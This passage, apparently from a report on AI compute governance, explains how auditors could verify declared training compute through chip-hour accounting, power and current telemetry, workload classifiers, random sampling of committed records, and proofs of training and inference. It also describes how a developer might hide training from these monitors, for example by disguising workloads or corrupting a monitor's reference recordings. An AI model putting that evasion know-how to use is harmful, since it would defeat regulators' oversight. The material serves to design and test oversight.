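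Baker and colleagues compare chips with other things a regulator could count. Chips are suited to accounting because large numbers of them take up a lot of space and they have few uses outside AI. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they fit on small storage devices. Some data centres need little water for cooling. Electricity leaves a large physical footprint but has many other uses, so it is more useful for measuring what chips do than as the thing to limit.

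Accounting for known chips and searching for hidden ones are separate checks, and a small violation could go undetected by each. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as applying half the threshold to each check, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one.

### Three ways to account for the work

Baker and colleagues describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts chip-hours. Auditors measure how long the chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, and calculate how long the declared jobs should have taken:

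chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

This assumes that the developer ran its jobs efficiently. If the auditors set the best achievable utilisation too low, a developer that exceeds it has spare chip-hours for hidden work. If they set it too high, an honest developer cannot account for all its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared run of 8×10^25 FLOP takes 56.2 million chip-hours, but auditors who believe that 50% was achievable will accept only 44.9 million. At 50% utilisation, the other 11.2 million chip-hours could have supplied another 2×10^25 FLOP, which is the whole decision margin.

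Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the highest achievable utilisation from similar jobs on similar clusters, or from a theoretical model. Auditors could also help developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower the developers' power bills. Auditors may also need to test the peak rate, because a chip manufacturer could collude with the developer.

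Auditors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' energy use:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

They would then allow a fixed number of hardware operations for each operation in the declared jobs. The strictest allowance is one for one, but this would leave a quarter of the hardware operations unexplained if the developer's chips recompute the whole forward pass. Banning recomputation would make training less efficient. The method suits inference better, because running a finished model normally involves no recomputation. Its greater weakness is that the conversion from energy to operations depends on the developer's choices.

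The last method uses physical signatures, such as a job's pattern of power draw over time. Auditors count a chip-hour as explained only if its signature matches that of a verified job. They therefore need to know each declared job's signature on the hardware that ran it, and a signature recorded on their own chips may not match exactly. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out whether a developer could imitate a permitted signature while doing other work.

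### Where a ceiling can come from

| Source | Who controls it | Main weakness | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count × peak rate | Auditors, if they count the chips | Chips run well below their peak | A limit on operations |
| Facility power | Electricity company or auditors | Cooling and energy per operation vary | A loose limit on operations |
| Current into a chip or server | Auditors | Needs reliable examples of known work | The type of work |
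| Network taps | Auditors, with devices both sides have vetted | Analysis methods are undeveloped | Possibly which jobs ran |
| On-chip counters | Whoever controls the software | Software can falsify the readings | The type of work |
| Cloud bills | Cloud company | Bills record hours, not operations | A limit on chip-hours |

Multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate gives the safest ceiling, because no chip can exceed its peak. But at 40% utilisation, this ceiling is 2.5 times the true figure. If the 40,000 chips could also have run 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate, the ceiling rises to 6.15×10^26, and the sample needed for a 5% risk grows from 45 draws to 91.

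Facility power can be measured accurately, but it is hard to convert into a number of chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that the best billing meters are accurate to 0.1%, and other common classes to 0.2% or 0.5%. An H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds another 30% to 110%. A reading of 64 megawatts could therefore mean about 30,000 chips or 49,000. That range is too wide for the auditors in the example, who need to rule out hidden work equal to 6.5% of the cluster's capacity. Metering the chips separately from the cooling would help, but Baker and colleagues note that precise readings for individual chips may require changes to server design.

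Auditors can also check power meters against each other. The power entering a part of the network must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so a larger difference suggests an unmetered branch. Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Auditors could use such a comparison to check that no chips draw power from a cable that bypasses the meter.

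Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and auditors would check whether it fits the declared jobs. This could reveal much more about a job than a power reading. But a tap records only data in transit, so auditors would have to infer the computation between transfers. Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an open problem, and it has no measured error rate to compare with those of the other methods. Both sides would also have to inspect the taps to make sure they could not leak a developer's secrets.

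Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so their records can put an upper limit on how long a customer used each type of chip. The limit on total operations has to assume that every rented chip ran at its peak rate, though some may have sat idle. If a developer rents from several companies, auditors need the bills from all of them. There may be no bills for data centres the developer owns.

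### How much hidden work a power reading can conceal

Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits the number of operations. The limit is loose because some operations use far more energy than others. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the values the chip multiplied. The developer chooses both the format and the data, and a power meter doesn't measure either.

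Auditors therefore have to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including honest work at the top of its energy range. If the declared work used less than that, hidden work could have used the difference. The most that the energy reading allows is

hidden operations ≤ (a × declared operations + b) / c

Here a is the gap between the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, b is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything else, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

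In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case, declared 16-bit work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The gap of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation could power about 2.14 hidden operations of the type that uses the least energy, 0.51 picojoules each. Hidden work could therefore equal 90% of capacity (42% × 1.09 / 0.51). Uncertainty about the rest of the machine adds 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because it is a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity, and 8-bit operations can run twice as fast.

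The limit tightens as auditors learn more. The table illustrates this by applying the A100 percentages to the example of 40,000 chips; other chips would give different figures. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What auditors know or assume | Hidden work not ruled out, as a share of capacity | In the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% | 3.6×10^26 |
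| The energy the declared work uses when rerun | 34% | 1.05×10^26 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy as a tested language model | 7.1% | 2.2×10^25 |
| The chips were never cold and idle | 5.9% | 1.8×10^25 |

Only the last row is below the decision margin of 2×10^25 FLOP, and it takes up nine-tenths of that margin. Measuring the machine's overhead power directly would reduce that row's figure from 5.9% to 3.0%. But from the second row on, auditors need to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues think none of the ways to establish it can be deployed today. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at around 100% even if auditors rerun the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and an external meter would add errors from power conversion and cooling.

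### Telling training from other work

Most experiments with telemetry address the easier question of whether a chip is training a model at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings were collected once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in all. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. The readings reveal nothing about the model's weights or data.

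Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training across several GPUs, even when it had not seen that type of disguise before. It did worst on disguises that the researchers designed after studying an earlier version of it, catching 43% to 87% of those when they were new to it.

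An auditor can make up for a low detection rate by drawing a larger random sample. If the auditor could rely on catching 43% of the hidden training examined, the sample in the 40,000-chip example would grow from 45 draws to 106. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If 3.06% of short recordings of honest inference caused a false alarm, an auditor who examined 106 such recordings would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm.

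The counters have a more basic weakness that a better classifier cannot solve. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's software reads the counters, so the operator could report invented or old values. They therefore clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, where the operator's software could not alter the reading.

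From five-second recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. When each disguise was left out of the classifier's training data, it caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. All the recordings came from one chip, and they expect real use to require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

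A meter for the whole building would be much less intrusive. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and tracked it as its speed drifted. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Most of the American commercial meters that Parshall describes record data every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow.

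Only one of the eight disguises simulated seriously weakened detection. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected 87% of these runs within a day. In small experiments, the two strongest forms needed 93% and 267% more compute to train a model equally well. This is especially a problem for a developer trying to stay below a compute threshold, because the extra operations count toward it. The results still need testing in a real data centre, where other machinery with a regular cycle could also trigger the detector and energy storage could smooth out the pattern.

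### A monitor that learns only the declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss a disguise that its designers did not think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a monitor to recognise the declared work and flag everything else. The test used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million parameters. A coil around the chip's power cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours, covering idle time, inference, training and some non-AI work. The operator controlled the software but could not touch the coil.

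Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The model scored each new window by how much it differed from that work. Kimpson set a threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

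The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had learned from no examples of such training, disguised or not. For a more realistic test, Kimpson inserted short episodes of training into a day's recordings of text generation. The episodes that Kimpson scored lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all 188 of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The results of this test come from a day that Kimpson kept separate for testing, but the detection rates for disguised training come mostly from recordings used to develop the method.

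The single alarm occurred during 8.35 hours of idle time. None occurred during text generation, but Kimpson had less than half an hour of it to test. Such a short recording is compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is largely unknown.

Even one alarm in 8.8 hours would overwhelm auditors if they monitored every chip in a large cluster. If the rate for this one chip held across 40,000 chips monitored separately, auditors would get about 4,500 alarms an hour. The rate would have to be about 110,000 times lower for the whole cluster to produce one alarm a day. Kimpson did not test whether one sensor could cover several chips. A random sample would be more manageable. At the same rate, auditors would expect about five alarms from 45 chip-hours and could investigate each one.

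### When the monitor fails without warning

How well the monitor works depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work used to train the monitor and set its threshold. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time in the test. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because auditors would notice immediately that something was wrong.

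A corrupted reference can instead make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong. If the operator runs training while the auditors record the supposedly permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal. In Kimpson's test, training in about 5% of the windows that set the threshold completely hid the hardest disguise, and the monitor raised no extra alarms. An honest mistake can have a similar effect. When idle time was missing from the recordings the model learned from but present in those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

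If the monitor raises no alarms, auditors therefore cannot tell whether the chips are doing only permitted work or the monitor has stopped working. They can test the monitor by running some training themselves. In the case of the missing idle time, it flagged only 0.17% of known training, which exposed the fault. With the corrupted threshold, it flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed disguised training, so a test using ordinary training would have wrongly suggested that the monitor was working. Kimpson recommends using test jobs that closely resemble the permitted work, and having auditors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. A monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

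The method also cannot measure how much training took place. In the 40,000-chip example, the declared run takes about 56 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and the remaining 30 million are spent on other work or idle. A reliable monitor could help show that those 30 million hours contained no training. But training is permitted in the other 56 million, and the monitor would not show whether the chips had run at 40% or 50% utilisation. At 50%, the true total would be 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold.

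### How tight the ceiling has to be

Suppose that the auditors have verified every declared use exactly and no chips are missing from the inventory. The remainder is then the amount by which the ceiling exceeds the work that the chips actually did, and it must be smaller than the decision margin. As a share of the actual work, the excess has to be less than

(threshold − declared total) / actual work

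If the 40,000 chips performed 1.23×10^26 operations for all purposes, the limits are as follows:

| Declared total for the model (FLOP) | Decision margin (FLOP) | Largest excess in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 41% |
| 8×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 16% |
| 9×10^25 | 10^25 | 8% |
| 9.9×10^25 | 10^24 | 0.8% |

The peak-rate ceiling is 150% above the actual work, so it is too loose for any of these declarations unless auditors can also show how much capacity went unused. If they cannot reduce the remainder below the margin, they can still test it by sampling. A tighter limit on how much work each chip-hour could contain would reduce the number of draws.

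Accounting for a whole company's compute is much harder. For a developer with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips running at 40% utilisation for a year, a margin of 2×10^25 FLOP is only about 0.1% of the total. The best electricity meters are that accurate, but converting electricity use to operations is far less certain. Auditors would have to limit the accounting to the clusters that could have contributed to the model, and would need evidence that the other clusters could not have contributed.

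### When telemetry is independent of the developer

Telemetry is independent of a developer if no change the developer makes to its software or records can alter the auditors' conclusion without leaving evidence. This definition is analogous to the software independence of paper ballots.

On-chip counters do not meet this standard by default. Rahman and Tajdari say that when an operator controls its own hardware, their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings inside the chip, replace them on the way to the auditors, or alter the monitoring software. Without that protection, the counters look like separate evidence but come from the system under audit, like paper ballots from a hacked touchscreen machine.

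The same counter can be independent of one company but not of another. A developer that rents chips usually does not control the underlying machine, so the cloud company can take readings that the developer cannot alter. If the cloud company trains its own models, its readings and bills are not independent evidence about those models.

The developer's software cannot rewrite the readings of an external sensor that the auditors own, but the auditors' conclusion may still depend on the developer. A person can read a vote directly from a hand-marked ballot, but auditors need a conversion factor to turn power into operations and a reference recording to recognise a type of work. If the developer supplies the conversion factor or controls the chips during the recording, it can influence the result without touching the sensor. Multiplying the chip count by the peak rate gives the most independent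 ceiling if the auditors count the chips and test the peak rate themselves, although it is also one of the loosest.

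## Drawing and checking a sample of compute records

Independent measurements can bound how much work the chips did, but auditors still have to test the developer's account of what that work was. The developer first commits to its records. Someone then publishes a random seed, which determines which records the auditors draw and test against other evidence. In the earlier example of 40,000 chips over 90 days, they would draw 45 of the 86.4 million chip-hours.

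### Fixing the records before the draw

A developer can commit to a file by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the contents. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the developer cannot swap the file later. For millions of records, the developer would build a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. If each record includes some random characters, so that nobody can guess its contents, publishing the root reveals nothing about the records. To show that a record was in the tree, the developer hands over the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. With 86.4 million records, that is 27 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

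As with an election tally, the root has to be public before anyone can know the sample. Otherwise, the developer could falsify only the records that the auditors will skip. Repeating the draw would help a dishonest developer almost as much, because a sample with a 5% chance of missing the false records will miss them in about one of every 20 draws.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to enforce this order. The auditor picks a secret seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. Throughout the run, the developer publishes a chain of hashes of its work, each linked to the one before. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last hash, which freezes the chain, and only then reveals the seed. Committing to the seed early also protects the developer, because the auditor cannot choose records after seeing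 which look interesting. To prevent either side from choosing the seed, they can agree in advance to use a future number from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule.

The frozen chain does not prove that the developer still has the data behind it. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, so saving them at every step of a 100,000-step run would require 81,000 terabytes. The developer could instead save occasional copies and recompute the steps in between. It could also divide the run into windows, each with its own seed and deadline, and delete each window's data once the auditors have checked it. If the developer cannot produce a selected record, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count that as a failure and do not draw a replacement. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a failure by claiming to have lost the record.

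### Drawing records in proportion to size

Developers are more likely to log jobs than individual chip-hours, and jobs vary widely in size. Suppose one of 10,000 job records conceals all the undeclared training and accounts for 6.5% of the cluster's capacity. A sample of 45 draws will include that record about 0.45% of the time if every record has the same chance of selection, but about 95% of the time if the chance is proportional to job size.

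To draw jobs in proportion to their size, the auditors can number all the chip-hours and assign each job a range. The first job might cover numbers 1 to 500 and the next 501 to 2,300. For each draw, they combine the seed with the number of the draw, hash the result and convert it into a number from 1 to 86.4 million. That number identifies both a job and a chip-hour within it, so they don't have to test weeks of work. Anyone with the seed and the list of sizes can repeat the calculation.

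The sizes must be part of the commitment, or the developer could shift the ranges after the draw. As in the earlier bound, size means capacity, not declared training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give every training step the same chance of being drawn, which is reasonable within a single run because its steps are about the same size.

### Evidence that the chips save

The auditors now need evidence of what the chip did in the selected hour. In Shavit's proposal, this evidence comes from snapshots of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy the part of the weights held in its memory. The developer would store the copy. A hash of the copy would be kept in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or sent to a server that the inspectors trust.

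An inspector later checks the chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering. For each hash, the developer must supply a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in order and copies of the whole model saved during the run. Repeating the training described in a genuine transcript should reproduce the weights in the snapshot. Small runs need transcripts too, because a fragment of the weights doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that a developer cannot present one long run as several short ones.

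The calculation of how many chips to inspect depends on the chance that a single inspection reveals a prohibited run:

chance per inspection = L / (a × T × K) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

Here L is the compute limit, a is the number of operations a chip can perform per day, T is the length of the run in days and K is the number of chips the developer owns. The first part is the smallest share of the chips that could complete the run. The second part corresponds to s, and in it f is the number of snapshots per day and M is the number of days between inspections.

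For a limit of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, a year-long run needs at least 4,030 H100 chips, or 4% of a stock of 100,000. With a snapshot every ten days, s is 95% and each inspection has a 3.8% chance of finding the run, which gives the earlier figure of 60 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to find, and the same owner would need 771 inspections for a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit also considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each.

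The 95% applies to a chip that trained the model for the whole month. If the auditors drew single chip-hours, each hour would have only a 0.4% chance of containing a snapshot, and they would need about 11,000 draws in the 40,000-chip example. They would need 47 draws if they drew each chip with its log for the whole month.

Firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from saving snapshots. Auditors checking a compute total would have to treat an exempt chip like an unlisted one, unless they had other evidence of what it computed.

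### Rerunning part of the training

A transcript is useful only if auditors can tell whether it is genuine. Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to establish who had trained a model. The verifier picks two saved copies of the model that are k training steps apart. The verifier then repeats those steps from the earlier copy, using the recorded data, and compares the result with the later copy. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small limit, ε.

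In the 40,000-chip example, about 29 of the 45 selected chip-hours would fall within the declared training run. The auditors could not repeat one chip's work alone, because the chips exchange results at every step. If the run used all the chips at once, repeating a full hour for each of the 29 draws would take 1.16 million chip-hours, or 1.3% of the cluster's capacity. If a step takes ten seconds, repeating only one random step from each hour would take about 3,200 chip-hours.

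Re-execution can also expose an error that affects every record. The auditors can count the operations in a re-executed step and multiply by the number of steps, without using the developer's utilisation figure. This would expose the false figure of 32% in the earlier example, as long as the number of steps was correct.

The chance that a rerun would expose a deliberate fake is harder to estimate. Shavit reports that other researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original version of proof of learning. That version also did not consider that a developer under audit knows the true transcript and might be willing to use more compute on the fake than on the training itself. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Without one, auditors have no trustworthy value of s for a developer that is trying to deceive them.

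A transcript would be harder to fake if the developer had to commit to its settings and training data before the run starts, when it cannot know what the weights will be at each snapshot. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data as it learns. Auditors could also keep some of their tests secret, so the developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how they would examine it.

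### When a correct rerun gives a different result

Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that such differences can arise between types of hardware, and even on the same hardware if the operations run in a different order. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge.

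One response is to accept small differences, as *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) does for chains of AI tasks. The parties fix a distance measure and a threshold at the time of commitment, and a rerun within the threshold counts as a match. With any tolerance, an understatement small enough to pass would go undetected however large the sample.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) instead made reruns match exactly. "Optimistic" means the client accepts the training unless an auditor who repeats it finds a discrepancy. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the final result requires, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded numbers close to a rounding boundary. The auditor then rounds those numbers the same way. Srivastava and colleagues obtained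 identical results across three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

Their auditor repeats the entire training run, which takes as much compute as the original. If the two runs differ, comparing hashes can locate the first step where they diverge. Each comparison halves the range, so 17 are enough for 100,000 steps. An auditor could combine the exact rounding with random sampling and repeat only the selected segments, but nobody appears to have tried this on a model nearly as large as the largest ones.

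If the original run and the rerun use the same type of chip, the developer can also fix the order of operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The largest runs often split each layer of a model across several chips as well. Existing ways to make the communication between those chips repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%, though the effect on total training time may be much smaller.

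Even with a fixed order, hardware faults can change a number without causing an error message. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in training a model with 405 billion parameters. If each fault affected a different step of a 100,000-step run, a sample of 45 steps would have a 4% to 36% chance of including at least one faulty step, and an exact comparison would then fail even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

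### Proving a training step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the statement would be that a training step followed the committed procedure. The difficulty has been cost. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The largest training example that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list is one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, which changed only a small set of added weights. The proof took about 250 seconds on an A100.

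Their own design reduces the work by sampling twice. The auditor first selects a training step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips, and the auditor selects random values from the results. A program proves that each selected value follows from the committed weights and data, using the chips' actual rounding. If at least 1% of the values in a set are false, a random sample of 4,605 would miss all the false ones with a probability of at most 10^-20.

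The chance of choosing a false step usually limits detection the most. If 1% of the steps in a run are false, a random sample of 1,000 steps has about a 4×10^-5 chance of missing all of them. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of that size has only a 1% chance of including it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the following costs for a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million:

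| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the training repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million |
| Hashing results during the run | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Proof of one operation | $12 |
| Proof of one complete training step | $14,000 |
| Suggested mix of 10,610 proofs, mostly small | $326,000 |

At these prices, proving 45 complete steps would cost about $630,000, or 0.6% of the budget. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The design is affordable because almost all steps go unproved, so its cost cannot be compared directly with the older estimate.

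Understated compute should be easier to find than most kinds of cheating. If the model is larger than declared, its weights will not fit the committed structure. If the developer trained on extra data, some steps will use data that is missing from the commitment. A run with 25% more data than declared would have undeclared data in a fifth of its steps, and a random sample of 14 steps would include at least one of these more than 95% of the time. The chips communicate at every step, so an auditor with network taps could detect extra steps by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of declared steps. The taps also guard against consistent hashes that describe a run that never took place.

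The method is still only a design. Its overheads are estimates, except for the slowdown from making training repeatable. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider producing this proof the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would mean redesigning the method. They expect a working version to take about 36 months. The first version would exclude mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which are important for the most advanced models.

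### Anthropic's proofs of inference

Proofs that a finished model produced a particular reply are much more developed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The company providing the model first commits to its weights. It can then prove, without revealing them, that the committed model produced each reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

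The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. A single commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving a reply used about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

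Proving every reply would be impractical, but auditors would need proofs for only a sample. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, so auditors could let a company commit to its log and then choose which replies it must prove. If another model had produced 1% of the replies, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Proving 299 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes on one H100. The prototype cannot handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, and many real requests are far longer.

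*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a computation without a full proof. The provider commits to the computation's intermediate results and reveals a few entries along randomly chosen paths. The paper tests this method on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The method takes much less computation than a full proof, but an error confined to a few intermediate results could escape the sample.

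FlashProve's security argument has been checked more thoroughly than most. Its developers used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to show that a slow reference version of the checker accepts only valid statements. The faster version gave the same results as the reference version on every test. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean proofs and the working code describe exactly the same system.

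### Why a genuine job can leave room for a hidden one

A valid proof of inference shows that a particular model gives a particular reply to a prompt, but not which chip did the work, how long it took or what else the chip did in the same hour. Similarly, Shavit argues that publishing verified training transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

One proven reply accounts for very little compute. At two operations per active parameter, 1,024 tokens take about 3.5×10^13 operations, which an H100 running at its peak could finish in 0.035 seconds. Accounting for one chip-hour at 40% utilisation would take about 41,000 such requests. The auditors therefore need the complete log as well as the proofs. They can use the proofs to check that the sampled entries are genuine, and the log's total to check whether there were enough requests to keep the chips busy.

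The same gap affects re-execution. Suppose a record describes a full hour of inference, but the job needed only 42 minutes. A rerun would give the correct answers but leave 18 minutes unexplained. To notice this, the auditors would have to compare the time the job needs with the time in the record. In the 40,000-chip example, about 30 million chip-hours fall outside the declared training run. Hidden training that occupied 19% of each of those hours at the chips' peak speed would use up the whole decision margin of 2×10^25 FLOP. A timing check with a tolerance of 25% would therefore be too loose, even if every job in the records was genuine.

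Recording all the data that enters and leaves the chips could narrow the gap, because other work would probably leave traces in the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a record as raw evidence for checking declared jobs. The record covers only monitored clusters, not undeclared ones.

### The detection chance of each check

The value of s depends on the kind of error as much as on the method:

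| Check | Largest model tested | Detection chance | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | None | 95% for a chip that trains all month | Training on exempt chips |
| Rerun with a tolerance | No test near the largest models | Unknown for deliberate fakes | Anything within the tolerance |
| Exact rerun | 117 million parameters | Close to 100% for a wrong result | Other work in the same hour |
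| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion, one fine-tuning step | Close to 100% in theory, if at least 1% of values are false | Other work in the same hour |
| Proof of inference | 400 billion | Close to 100% for a substituted model | Other work in the same hour |

The auditors have to use the value of s for the error that is hardest to detect. If the developer can hide training beside a genuine job, proofs that expose almost every false job do not raise that value. If the auditors rely on the telemetry classifier described earlier to detect the hidden training, they still need 106 draws, however good the proofs are.

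### Who can carry out the check

In an election audit, anyone can check the random draw, and observers can watch people read the ballots. The draw of compute records can be just as public, but testing a record by rerunning the computation requires the model's weights and training data. Developers would be reluctant to give these to a regulator, and even more reluctant to give them to a foreign government.

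Shavit's solution is a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer at first hands over only hashes of its files, then loads the files themselves into the cluster for the test. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the selected training segments and reports whether they passed. The inspectors never see the files. The cluster must be able to train the model, at least briefly. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters would take up 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs considerably more memory. Both sides would also have to be satisfied that the equipment neither leaks data nor reports false results.

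Zero-knowledge proofs could let far more people do the checking. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the final proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop could verify it in milliseconds. The verifier would learn the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not its weights, data or detailed structure. A regulator, a rival company and a foreign government could all check the same proof. They would still have to trust whoever installed the network taps, because the proof compares the developer's hashes with what the taps recorded.

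## Chip inventories and chips missing from the list

A rerun, a proof or a power reading covers only chips that the auditors know about. A developer who submits an inventory claims that every listed chip exists and is where the developer says it is, and that no relevant chip is missing from the list. Auditors can test whether the listed chips exist by sampling the list, but they need a chip count from another source to test whether the list is complete.

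### What a sample of listed chips can show

Suppose a developer lists 100,000 chips. The auditors draw 299 at random, go to each one and check its serial number against the list. If at least 1% of the entries were false, the sample would include a false entry about 95% of the time. If all 299 match, the auditors can accept, at a risk of 5%, that at least 99,000 of the listed chips are in place.

If the developer also has 20,000 chips in an undeclared building, the auditors will get the same 299 matches, and even visiting every listed chip would not reveal the others.

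An upper limit on the unlisted chips has to come from records that the developer does not control:

unlisted chips ≤ outside upper limit − listed chips confirmed in place

If outside records show that the developer has at most 104,000 chips, and all 100,000 listed chips are in place, at most 4,000 are unlisted. If sampling has confirmed that only 99,000 are in place, up to 5,000 could be unlisted. A listed chip that is running in another building counts as unlisted because sensors in the declared building do not measure its work.

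### Where an outside count could come from

| Record | Upper limit it could give | Chips it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sales | Chips sold to the developer | Resold chips, purchases through front companies, other makers' chips |
| Customs data | Chips that entered a country | Smuggled chips, older stock |
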